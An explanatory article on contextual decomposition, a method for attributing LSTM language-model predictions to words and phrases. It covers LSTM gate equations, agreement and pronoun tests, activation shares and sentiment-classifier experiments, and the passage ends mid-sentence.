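# Contextual decomposition: explaining the predictions of LSTM language models

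## LSTM language models and the problem of explaining a prediction

Contextual decomposition is a method for explaining individual outputs of long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that process a text one word at a time and carry information forward in lists of numbers. An analyst picks a word or phrase, and the method calculates how much of the network's score came from it and how much from everything else. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced the method in *Beyond Word Importance* for networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, extended it to language models, which predict the next word, and used it to study what determines the number of a verb and the gender of a pronoun in such a network's predictions.

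### From words to probabilities

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text begins "Thanks for all the", and the model assigns a probability to "fish" as the next word.

The network computes with numbers, so it first looks up each word in a learned table to get a list of numbers called a word vector or embedding. Training tends to give similar vectors to words with similar meanings and functions. The vectors can also encode grammatical number. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) examined the word vectors of a small LSTM trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. The main direction of variation among these vectors separated singular from plural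 nouns almost perfectly. The network could not have used the final "-s", because it received each word as an indivisible symbol.

A recurrent network combines the current word's vector with the hidden state, a vector carried over from the previous step, to produce a new hidden state. In principle the hidden state can hold information about everything since the start of the text. In the simplest recurrent networks it does this poorly, because it must both supply what the current prediction needs and preserve what later predictions will need. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full". The verb "was" is easy to predict because it comes straight after "airline", but "were" is harder because it agrees with "flights", which is further back, and the singular noun "airline" is closer. These networks are also hard to train because the error signal that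 adjusts the weights tends to shrink towards zero as it passes back through many steps.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997 as a remedy. It adds a second vector, the cell state, as a longer-term store. It also adds gates, vectors of values between 0 and 1 that scale other values and so control what enters the cell, what stays in it and what leaves. At position $t$, where $x_t$ is the word vector, a modern LSTM language model computes:

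| Equation | What it does |
|---|---|
| $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$ | The forget gate sets how much of each entry of the old cell state remains. |
| $i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$ | The input gate sets how much new content enters each entry. |
| $g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$ | The candidate is the new content itself, with values between −1 and 1. |
| $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ | The new cell state adds what remains of the old content to what enters of the new. |
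| $o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$ | The output gate sets how much of the cell affects the output at this step. |
| $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ | The hidden state is the part of the cell's content that the output gate lets through. |
| $z_t = D h_t + b_d$ | The decoder, the last layer, turns the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for each word of the vocabulary. |
| $p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t)$ | Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. |

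The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The matrices $W$, $V$ and $D$ hold weights that the network learns in training and then applies unchanged at every position. Each $b$ is a learned constant that the network adds regardless of the input. Most texts call these constants bias terms, but Jumelet and colleagues call them intercepts, which leaves the word "bias" free for its social sense.

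Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, worked out what a single entry of the cell would have to do to carry the subject's grammatical number through a sentence like "The boy near the cars greets". At "boy", the forget gate drops to 0 and clears the old content, while the input gate rises to 1 and the candidate writes a value that stands for singular. During "near the cars", the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so "cars" does not change that entry. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the output gate opens and the decoder receives the stored value. This scheme is theoretical, but Lakretz and colleagues also found two units in a trained network that come close to it. Even in this scheme, "boy" does not produce the outcome alone, because the gates that protect its stored value depend partly on the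 words that follow.

This kind of network is unidirectional, so the hidden state at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. A bidirectional network runs a second LSTM from the end of the text to the beginning and joins the two hidden states, so every position reflects the whole text. This helps when the whole text is available from the start, but it rules out next-word prediction because the backward LSTM would already have read the word being predicted.

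Networks also differ in their outputs. A classifier gives one answer per text. Murdoch and colleagues passed only the final hidden state to a softmax to classify the text as positive or negative. A language model has an output at every position, and each output covers the entire vocabulary. An analyst therefore has one decision to explain for a ten-word review, but ten for a ten-word sentence in a language model, each a choice among tens of thousands of words.

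### The Gulordava network

Much of the research on syntax in LSTMs, including work by Lakretz and colleagues and by Jumelet and colleagues, concerns one unidirectional language model. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues trained and released it in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). The model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, word vectors with 650 entries, and two LSTM layers of 650 units each. The first layer takes the word vector as input, the second takes the first layer's hidden state, and the decoder takes the second layer's hidden state.

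Gulordava and colleagues took 90 million words of English Wikipedia, set aside one ninth for validation, and replaced all but the 50,000 most frequent words with a placeholder. They did the same for Italian, Hebrew and Russian. The LSTMs were trained only to predict the next word, and nothing in the task singled out subjects, verbs or grammatical number. The five best English models reached an average perplexity of 52.1 on the validation text, which is roughly equivalent to choosing each next word from 52 equally likely ones. Transformers, which connect the words of a text through attention instead of a running state, have since replaced LSTMs as the main language models.

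### The verb and the pronoun

English verbs in the present tense agree in number with their subject. In "The keys on the table are", the verb agrees with the plural "keys", not with the nearer, singular "table". Linzen and colleagues turned this rule into a test for neural networks. They use the term "agreement attractor" for a noun like "table" that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. The simplest shortcut, making the verb agree with the most recent noun, fails when there is an attractor. Attractors also mislead people. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) describe the classic experiments, in which people continuing "The keys to the cabinet" wrongly produced "is" more often than when the second noun matched the first in number.

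To test a language model, researchers feed it the sentence up to the verb and compare the probabilities of the two verb forms. The model passes if the correct form is more probable. Neither form has to be the most probable next word, and neither ever was in the meaningless sentences that Gulordava and colleagues constructed as a harder test.

Researchers kept using the task when they moved on to transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare explanation methods on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. In November 2026, *Beyond Patching* included it among the tasks for a method of finding circuits inside networks, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used Linzen and colleagues' corpus to track how the transformer Pythia-410M learned agreement.

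The pronoun case concerns anaphora, the use of an expression that takes its reference from an earlier one. Jumelet and colleagues give the example "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him". A reader connects "she" with "nun" by gender. But when a language model has read only as far as "because", "he" and "she" are equally good continuations, since either the monk or the nun may have been nice, so the model's choice can't be scored for accuracy. If the model gives "she" a higher probability, that preference should come from "nun" and not from "monk" or a general bias in the network, but the output probability alone cannot show its source.

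### Why a correct answer does not identify its cause

Subject-verb agreement does have right answers, but a right answer doesn't show how the network reached it either. Suppose a network prefers "bark" to "barks" after "dogs in the neighbourhood often". It may have identified "dogs" as the plural subject. But Gulordava and colleagues point out that it may equally have learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, without tracking the sentence's structure.

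They tried to prevent the network from relying on meaning by replacing the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, in the spirit of Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas". In English, average accuracy fell from 81.0 to 74.1 per cent. This modest drop suggests that the network did not rely mainly on meaning, though the English test used only 41 original sentences. Average accuracy also doesn't show how the network arrived at "bark" in a particular sentence.

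A model can also use word order as a shortcut to predict a verb's number. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the common nouns before each verb, without the prepositions, verbs and other words that mark structure, and it still predicted the verb's number with an error rate of 4.2 per cent. Most subjects are close to their verbs, so a cruder rule usually gives the same answer as the grammatical one. Sentences with attractors distinguish some of these cruder rules from the grammatical one, but not all. For example, taking the number of the first noun still gives the right answer for "The keys on the table".

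It is also possible that no word in the sentence is responsible for the prediction. A network that always preferred plural verbs would be right about every plural subject. Such a preference could arise from word frequency. Lakretz and colleagues (2019) note that English plural forms like "greet" are also the infinitive and the form for "I" and "you", so they are almost always more frequent than singular forms like "greets". The decoder's intercepts could encode this preference, because they add the same amount to a word's logit after any sentence.

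### Attribution

An attribution method is supposed to tell these cases apart by assigning each part of a single input a share of the responsibility for a single output. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) uses the two-word text "great food". If a sentiment classifier gives this text a logit of 3 for "positive", an attribution might credit 2.7 to "great" and 0.3 to "food" (the figures are invented). A reader would conclude that the prediction depends almost entirely on the adjective.

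That conclusion can sound sensible without being true of the network. Poerner and colleagues give the example of the surname "Kolstad", which appears 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network that sorts posts by topic therefore probably learns to treat the name as a sign of electronics. A human annotator did not mark the name as relevant, but an explanation method did, and it probably reflected the network's behavior more accurately.

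Assigning credit for a prediction also requires a comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of whatever is under study. A black image works as the baseline for images, but the choice is less obvious for text. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros, while Murdoch and colleagues chose a sequence of full stops after long experiments with the same method.

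Four other attribution methods serve as points of comparison for contextual decomposition:

- Gradient times input multiplies each word vector by the gradient of the score, that is, by how steeply the score changes when that vector changes slightly.
- Occlusion, or leave one out, replaces a word's vector with zeros and records how much the score falls.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
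- Layer-wise relevance propagation sends the score backwards through the network and divides it at each unit in proportion to what each input contributed, with a special rule for gates.

These methods can score the same word differently, partly because of how they calculate the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. LSTM gates can cause the same problem, because a sigmoid is nearly flat when its value is near 0 or 1.

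An LSTM's prediction is hard to attribute to individual words because a logit is not a plain sum with one term for each word, largely because of the products in the cell update. When the network reaches "table" in "The keys on the table", the old cell state $c_{t-1}$ contains information from "keys". The forget gate $f_t$, whose value depends on both "table" and the earlier words, scales that state. The result goes into the new cell state as a single number per entry, with no record of how much came from each word. Contextual decomposition splits every state into two parts, one for the chosen phrase and one for the rest, and carries both through the equations.

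## Splitting the hidden state into two parts

Contextual decomposition (CD) measures the contribution of a phrase in focus, the word or run of neighbouring words that the analyst has chosen. It writes the hidden state and the cell state at every position as sums of two vectors:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t \qquad\qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The inside part $\beta$ contains what came from the phrase alone, and the outside part $\gamma$ contains the rest, including any effect that the phrase and the surrounding words produce together.

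The decoder's matrix can multiply each part separately, so the logits split too:

$$z_t = D\beta_t + D\gamma_t + b_d$$

After "The boy near the cars", the entry for "greets" in $D\beta_t$ is the contribution of the phrase in focus to the logit of "greets". If this entry is 1 and the phrase contributes nothing to the logit of "greet", the phrase multiplies the ratio of the probability of "greets" to that of "greet" by $e$, about 2.7. The decoder's intercept $b_d$ stays separate because it does not depend on any input word.

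Countless pairs of vectors $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to the hidden state $h$, including the pair where $\beta$ is zero and $\gamma$ is $h$. CD therefore needs a rule that carries both parts through the LSTM's equations and assigns the phrase a sensible share at each step. Two features of those equations make this difficult.

The sigmoid and tanh functions are not additive. For example, tanh(2) + tanh(−1) = 0.964 − 0.762 = 0.202, but tanh(2 − 1) = 0.762. CD therefore can't pass the two parts through tanh separately and add the results.

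The LSTM's gates also multiply other values. For example, the input gate $i_t$ multiplies the candidate $g_t$, and both depend on the phrase and its context, so their product contains terms in which the phrase's effect on one multiplies the context's effect on the other. CD divides the output of each nonlinear function among its inputs. It then expands each product and assigns each term to one of the two parts.

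### The earlier cell decomposition

CD grew out of a simpler method that gives each word one score. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, started from the cell update, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. Substituting this equation into itself, from an empty cell onwards, turns the final cell state into a sum with one term per word:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = f_T \odot \cdots \odot f_{j+1} \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

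The term $e_j$ is the content that the network wrote to the cell at word $j$, scaled by every forget gate since then. This sum still has to pass through tanh on its way to the hidden state. Murdoch and Szlam add the words one at a time, in the order of the text, and credit each word with the change it makes:

$$\tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_j) - \tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_{j-1})$$

This is a telescoping sum. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the differences add up to exactly $\tanh(c_T)$. Multiplying each difference by the output gate and the decoder's weights gives the corresponding word's contribution to a logit.

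They also tried a simpler score based on $\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})$, the change when the network reads word $j$. This score leaves out the effect of later forget gates on that word's content, and it often marked unimportant words as important.

To compare the scores, Murdoch and Szlam extracted phrases that consistently favoured one class and built a classifier from them. The classifier goes down a ranked list of these phrases and gives a text the class of the first phrase that appears in it. On Yelp reviews, it reached 86.5 per cent accuracy with phrases from the cell decomposition, 81.2 per cent with the simpler score and 65.0 per cent with a score based on gradients. The LSTM itself reached 95.3 per cent. On single sentences from film reviews, the simpler score did slightly better than the cell decomposition, with 77.4 per cent against 76.2 per cent. The results may differ between the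 two datasets because forget gates can erase more content in a long text.

Some of the classifier's mistakes came from context. For example, it took "gets the job done" as a sign of a positive review, but the sentence went on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental". The LSTM correctly classified that sentence as negative.

The cell decomposition has a similar limitation, because it credits word $j$ with all of $i_j \odot g_j$. When a network reads "good" after "not", its hidden state already carries information from "not", which affects both the input gate and the candidate. The cell decomposition still credits "good" with the whole product, including the joint effect of the two words, whereas CD divides the product up.

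### Activation shares

At each step, a gate adds up four things before it applies the sigmoid: a term from the current word, one from the inside part of the previous hidden state, one from the outside part, and the intercept. CD assigns each of them a portion of the result, its activation share, written $L$. If $y_1$ to $y_4$ are the four inputs, then:

$$\sigma(y_1 + y_2 + y_3 + y_4) = L_\sigma(y_1) + L_\sigma(y_2) + L_\sigma(y_3) + L_\sigma(y_4)$$

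A telescoping sum could supply these shares, but it needs an order. The words of a text come in one, while the inputs to a gate all arrive at once. The choice makes a large difference, as a tanh with the inputs 2 and −1 shows:

| Order | Share of 2 | Share of −1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 first | 0.964 | −0.202 | 0.762 |
| −1 first | 1.523 | −0.762 | 0.762 |
| Average of both | 1.244 | −0.482 | 0.762 |

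Murdoch and colleagues take the average over all orders. With two inputs, the share of $y_1$ is:

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change when $y_1$ comes first, and the second is the change when it comes after $y_2$. The same principle applies to more inputs, with 6 possible orders for three inputs and 24 for four.

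In the example, the share of 2 is 1.244, although tanh never exceeds 1. This is possible because adding 2 after −1 raises the output from −0.762 to 0.762, a change of 1.523. The negative share of −1 offsets the excess. An activation share is therefore not the output the unit would give for that input alone, which for 2 would be 0.964.

This way of averaging comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a group's gain among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join. In CD, the members are the two to four inputs summed inside one sigmoid or tanh, and the gain from any subset is the function's output for the sum of that subset minus its output for zero.

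Murdoch and colleagues describe their shares as an approximation to Shapley values, while Jumelet and colleagues say the averaging corresponds to calculating those values. For a single tanh, the shares are exactly the Shapley values of its inputs when the average includes all orders. They are not the Shapley values of the words with respect to the final logit, because calculating those would require running the network on every subset of the words. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 subsets, and a forty-word sentence has about a trillion. CD applies the averaging only inside each function, where four inputs have 16 subsets.

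### The intercept and the missing half

The tanh of 0 is 0, so the shares of a tanh add up to its output. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the same calculation gives shares that add up to 0.5 less than the sigmoid's output. For example, with inputs 2 and −1, the shares are 0.421 and −0.190, which add up to 0.231, but the output is 0.731.

The missing half matters because gates multiply other values. If neither part included it, every forget gate would drop half of the old cell state from the decomposition, and the two parts would no longer add up to the real state. Murdoch and colleagues write out the formula only for tanh and say that the sigmoid's shares follow by analogy, so they don't specify which part gets the half.

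The code settles how the intercept's share is computed. INK Lab, a research group at the University of Southern California, includes an adapted CD program under Murdoch's 2018 licence in its repository *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020). The program sets the intercept's share to the full activation of the intercept, $\sigma(b)$, so an intercept of 0 gets a share of 0.5. The phrase and the context divide only the difference between $\sigma(b)$ and the gate's actual value.

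This follows from another decision by Murdoch and colleagues. They put the intercept first in every order and average only over the orders of the remaining inputs, because they saw better results that way. If $u$ is the input from the phrase and $v$ the input from the context, the phrase's share of a gate is:

$$L_\sigma(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(b + u) - \sigma(b)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(b + u + v) - \sigma(b + v)\big]$$

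One can read $\sigma(b)$ as the value the gate would have with no other input. The shares of the phrase and the context then measure how far each moves the gate from that value. The intercept's share is also the same at every position in every sentence.

Jumelet and colleagues object that fixing the intercept's position gives it a relatively large share, because the size of the other inputs no longer affects that share. They return to averaging over all orders. For a gate with an intercept of 1 and an input of 2 from the phrase, the phrase's share is 0.222 when the intercept comes first and 0.301 when both orders are averaged. The intercept's share falls by the difference.

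Putting the intercept first can also lower its share when the other inputs partly cancel it. If the intercept is 2 and the phrase's input is −1, the intercept's share of the sigmoid's output above 0.5 is 0.381 when it comes first, but 0.421 when averaged over both orders. Coming first raises the intercept's share when the other inputs point in the same direction as it does.

The scores also depend on what is treated as one input. If the 2 in the earlier tanh example consists of 1 from the current word and 1 from the inside part of the previous hidden state, they get 1.244 as a single input. As two separate inputs alongside the −1, they get a total of 1.337. Murdoch and colleagues' equations keep the current word separate, while Jumelet and colleagues' equations and the program from INK Lab first add it to the inside or the outside. Two implementations of CD can thus give somewhat different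 scores for the same network and sentence.

### Which products count as inside

The current word is first added to the inside while the network is reading the phrase in focus, and to the outside at every other position. Every gate and every candidate then has three shares. In the equations below, $f^\beta$ is the inside's share of the forget gate, $f^\gamma$ the outside's and $f^b$ the intercept's, and the same superscripts apply to $i$ and $g$.

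The cell update has two products. The forget gate times the old cell gives three shares times two parts, or six terms. The input gate times the candidate gives three shares times three shares, or nine terms. CD places five of these fifteen terms inside and ten outside:

| | Old cell, inside | Old cell, outside | Candidate, inside | Candidate, outside | Candidate, intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
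| **Gate, inside** | in | out | in | out | in |
| **Gate, outside** | out | out | out | out | out |
| **Gate, intercept** | in | out | in | out | out |

The gate in the table is the forget gate for the two columns about the old cell and the input gate for the three columns about the candidate. A term goes inside if it combines the phrase with itself or the phrase with an intercept. Any contact with the context sends it outside. Written as equations:

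$$\beta^c_t = (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^\beta \odot (g^\beta + g^b) + i^b \odot g^\beta$$

$$\gamma^c_t = f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1} + f^\gamma \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^\gamma \odot g_t + (i^\beta + i^b) \odot g^\gamma + i^b \odot g^b$$

The two parts add up to the ordinary cell update. The method assigns terms that combine the phrase with an intercept to the phrase, which would otherwise get very little credit. The phrase's content has to pass through a gate to reach the cell, and much of what that gate lets through may be due to its intercept.

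In one example of the rule, the network writes to an empty cell. The candidate's inputs are 2 from the phrase, −1 from the context and 0 from the intercept, which gives them shares of 1.244, −0.482 and 0 in its value of 0.762. The input gate's inputs are all 0, so the gate is 0.5 and CD assigns that whole value to the intercept. The network writes 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.381 to the cell, which CD splits into 0.622 inside and −0.241 outside. With the gate at 0.5, the network could not have written more than 0.5, so the inside part is again larger than any value the real cell could have received at this step.

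The network adds the product of the two bias terms, $i^b \odot g^b$, to its cell state at every step, regardless of the word. Murdoch and colleagues always assign this product to the outside part. INK Lab's program assigns it to the inside part while the network is reading the phrase in focus, so each word in the phrase gets the product from its own position. Jumelet and colleagues do the same and credit the method to *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018), which extended CD to other kinds of networks.

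Under Murdoch and colleagues' rule, both inside parts stay at zero until the phrase begins, because every inside term depends on the phrase. During the phrase, each new word adds to the inside parts through the gates and the candidate. After the phrase, new words can no longer add to them, but the inside part of the hidden state still feeds into the next step's gates and candidate. The network can therefore keep writing content to the cell that CD attributes to the phrase alone.

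The rule also limits what a phrase can get credit for. Suppose the word "but" closes the forget gate and so clears a positive impression from the first half of a review. If "but" is the phrase in focus, this effect is the product of its share of the forget gate and the old outside content. In the table, that product belongs to the outside part, so the score for "but" omits what may be its main function in the sentence.

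### A forget step in numbers

When a later word erases something that the phrase wrote, CD also counts the erasure as outside. Suppose that after the phrase ends, one entry of the cell is 0.6, the sum of 0.8 inside and −0.2 outside. The forget gate then gets 0 from the phrase, −2 from a later word and +2 from its intercept. These inputs sum to 0, so the gate is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the network writes nothing new at this step, the entry falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

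The intercept's share of the gate is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. The phrase has no input to the gate, so its share is 0. The later word takes the difference between the gate's actual value and its resting value, 0.5 − 0.881 = −0.381. CD then combines the shares with the old cell:

| Product | Value | Part |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase's share × old inside | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | inside |
| Intercept's share × old inside | 0.881 × 0.8 = 0.705 | inside |
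| Later word's share × old inside | −0.381 × 0.8 = −0.305 | outside |
| Whole gate × old outside | 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1 | outside |

The new value is 0.705 inside and −0.405 outside, for a total of 0.3. The gate has halved the cell's total value, but the inside part has lost only about an eighth of its value. That loss comes from the intercept, which would have closed the gate slightly even if the later word had not affected it. The later word's own effect appears as a negative amount in the outside part.

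If the later word contributes −20 instead of −2, the gate closes almost completely and the cell's value drops to practically 0. The inside part is still 0.705, and the outside part is −0.705, which cancels it. The inside part shows how much of the phrase's content would have remained if the later word had not affected the gate, so it can be large even when the network has kept nothing.

This may suit an analyst studying a review in which later words reverse an earlier compliment, because the compliment keeps its own positive score and the reversal counts as part of the context's contribution. It is less suitable for measuring how much of the phrase's information the network still holds.

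The rule moves a phrase's content from the inside part to the outside part when a later word preserves that content. If the intercept is −2, the gate would be nearly shut without the later word. If the later word contributes +4, the gate opens to 0.881, and most of the phrase's 0.8 stays in the cell. Only the intercept's share of the gate, 0.119, counts towards the inside part, which falls to about 0.10. The other 0.61 goes to the outside part because the later word kept the gate open.

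This case resembles the scheme that Lakretz and colleagues worked out for "The boy near the cars greets", in which the forget gate must stay open during "near the cars" to preserve the number of "boy". If those words hold the gate open, CD moves much of the subject's number to the outside, even though the number came from "boy". Jumelet and colleagues later let the analyst count such terms as inside.

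### From the cell to the logit

The cell state then passes through tanh and the output gate. The tanh has only two inputs here, the inside and outside parts of the cell, and no intercept, so CD averages each part's contribution over the two orders of adding them. The forget step above left an inside part of 0.705 and an outside part of −0.405. Their shares of the tanh are 0.641 and −0.350, which add up to 0.291, or tanh(0.3).

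CD then multiplies both shares by the output gate as a whole:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t) \qquad\qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t)$$

With an output gate of 0.5, this entry of the hidden state is 0.146, the sum of an inside part of 0.321 and an outside part of −0.175. The phrase's contribution is more than twice the entry's value. If the decoder's weight from this entry to some word is 2, the phrase contributes 2 × 0.321 = 0.642 to that word's logit through this entry. The phrase's contributions through the other entries are calculated the same way and added to this one.

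Like the forget gate, the output gate depends on the current word, the previous hidden state and an intercept, so CD could split it into shares as well. Murdoch and colleagues decided against this because it did not improve their results. INK Lab's program still contains commented-out lines for splitting the output gate. Jumelet and colleagues split it in their version of CD.

Whether to split the output gate matters when a later word opens it. Suppose the phrase's share of the cell's tanh is 0.6, and the output gate gets 0 from the phrase, −2 from its intercept and +4 from the current word, so it opens to 0.881. If the gate is left whole, the phrase's part of the hidden state is 0.528. Splitting the gate by the rule for forget gates would reduce that part to 0.072 and move 0.457, the current word's effect, to the other part.

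CD therefore treats the forget and output gates differently. When the forget gate at a later word keeps the phrase's content in the cell, CD assigns most of that content to the outside part, but when the output gate at a later word lets the content out, CD still gives the phrase full credit. This treatment of the output gate does not quite fit the definition of the inside part as the contribution of the phrase alone, because the context helps to set the gate. Murdoch and colleagues give only an empirical reason for it.

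The context also affects the inside part through the activation shares. Half of the formula for the phrase's share measures how much the phrase changes the gate when the context's input is already present, so the share shrinks if the context has pushed the gate to a flat part of the sigmoid. The same phrase can therefore have different inside parts in different sentences, even at its last word.

So a CD score is not what the network would produce if it read the phrase by itself. In a related test on an image network, Singh and colleagues compared CD's split with the activations the network produced when they blanked out everything except a chosen patch, and when they blanked out only the patch. The results were similar in the early layers and visibly different in the later ones.

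### The cost of a score

CD requires no additional training and doesn't change the network's weights. To score a phrase, it runs the network once from left to right, keeping two vectors wherever the ordinary calculation keeps one. It multiplies both by the same weight matrices and evaluates each sigmoid and tanh for a few different sums. Singh and colleagues say one run takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

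Once the program has $\beta_t$, one multiplication by the decoder's matrix gives the phrase's contribution to the logit of every word in the vocabulary, which has 50,000 words in the Gulordava network. The same run also gives these contributions at every later position in the sentence.

Each phrase needs its own run, because the choice of phrase determines which words are treated as inside it. The documentation of diagnnose, the software library in which Jumelet and colleagues published their code, also specifies a separate forward pass for each input whose contribution the analyst wants. Scoring every word of a ten-word sentence takes 10 runs. Scoring every sequence of consecutive words, including single words, takes 55 runs for that sentence and 820 for a forty-word review.

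The program can check each run by adding the inside and outside contributions at the end. The sum should equal the network's normal logits minus the decoder's intercepts, and a comment in INK Lab's program recommends this test. The test catches arithmetic mistakes, such as assigning half of a gate to neither part, but it cannot show whether the division between phrase and context is right, since any of the rules discussed above would pass.

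## Scores for phrases and for interactions between words

In a sentiment classifier, CD can score a single word, a whole phrase, or the interaction between two parts of a phrase. Each word and each phrase gets its own run, and a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores. The difference is the interaction score. If $A$ and $B$ are two parts of a phrase and $s$ is the CD score, then:

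$$I(A,B) = s(A \cup B) - s(A) - s(B)$$

### Why adding word scores cannot express negation

Adding up fixed scores for individual words can't capture how "not" reverses the meaning of "good" and "bad". "Not good" should have a negative score and "not bad" a positive one, but "not" would add the same amount to both, so "bad" would need a higher score than "good".

Methods such as integrated gradients avoid this contradiction because a word's score can change from one sentence to another. But they still divide a total among the single words in each sentence, which can mislead. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "not interesting". Occlusion assigns "interesting" a negative score in this phrase because removing the word makes the phrase less negative. The scores don't show that "not" reversed the meaning of "interesting".

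CD can represent the reversal because LSTM gates multiply. In an invented example, the network reads "good" after "not". One entry of its input gate has shares of −0.4 from "not", 0.3 from "good" and 0.5 from the intercept. The candidate's shares are −0.9 from "not", 0.6 from "good" and 0 from the intercept. The amount the network writes to the cell then splits as follows:

| In focus | Products that count as inside | Inside part |
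|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| "not" | (−0.4) × (−0.9) + 0.5 × (−0.9) | −0.09 |
| "not good" | (−0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5) × (−0.9 + 0.6) | −0.12 |

The interaction is −0.12 − 0.48 + 0.09 = −0.51, which is the sum of the two products that combine the words, −0.4 × 0.6 and 0.3 × (−0.9). CD counts these products as inside when both words are in focus and as outside when only one is. If higher values favour a positive review, "good" keeps its positive score, "not" is nearly neutral, and the interaction makes the phrase negative.

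The separation is not perfectly clean. Because activation shares depend on the context, the score for "good" alone can contain some of the interaction. Jin and colleagues object that the surplus from combining two phrases is well defined only if the score of each is independent of the other. Their alternative, sampling and contextual decomposition, uses a language model to generate many different contexts for the phrase. At each activation function, it averages the difference that the phrase's input makes across those contexts:

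$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the function's total input in a sampled context, and $\beta$ is the phrase's part of it.

### The 2018 sentiment experiments

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two LSTM classifiers. The first was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews of 2 to 52 words in which people have labelled the sentiment of each review and of every phrase in its parse trees. It had 168 hidden units and reached 87.2 per cent accuracy. The second was trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews averaging about 160 words, and had an error rate of 4.6 per cent. To save computation, the researchers computed CD scores only for Yelp reviews of at most 40 words.

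They first compared each method's word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up one learned weight per word. Its accuracy on the film reviews was 83.2 per cent. The correlations were:

| Method | Film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
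| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |

CD had the highest correlation on film reviews, by a small margin over integrated gradients. On Yelp, the older cell decomposition did better.

The methods differed more on phrases whose sentiment conflicts with their surroundings. In the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", the word "favorite" is strongly positive according to the logistic regression, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The four methods other than CD scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

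Murdoch and colleagues then searched the Yelp reviews for other phrases of up to five words that contained a part whose sentiment strongly opposed that of the whole phrase. The scores of positive and negative parts had nearly identical distributions under the other methods, while CD clearly separated them.

They repeated the test on longer passages, using film reviews in which a phrase covering between one third and two thirds of the text had the opposite label to the whole review. One review begins with "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" but ends with "it gets harder and harder to understand her choices".

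A one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. To compute it, take the share of positive phrases scoring above a threshold, subtract the share of negative phrases scoring above it, and find the largest difference across all thresholds. CD reached 0.74, a difference of 74 percentage points. Gradient times input reached 0.61, leave one out 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0.

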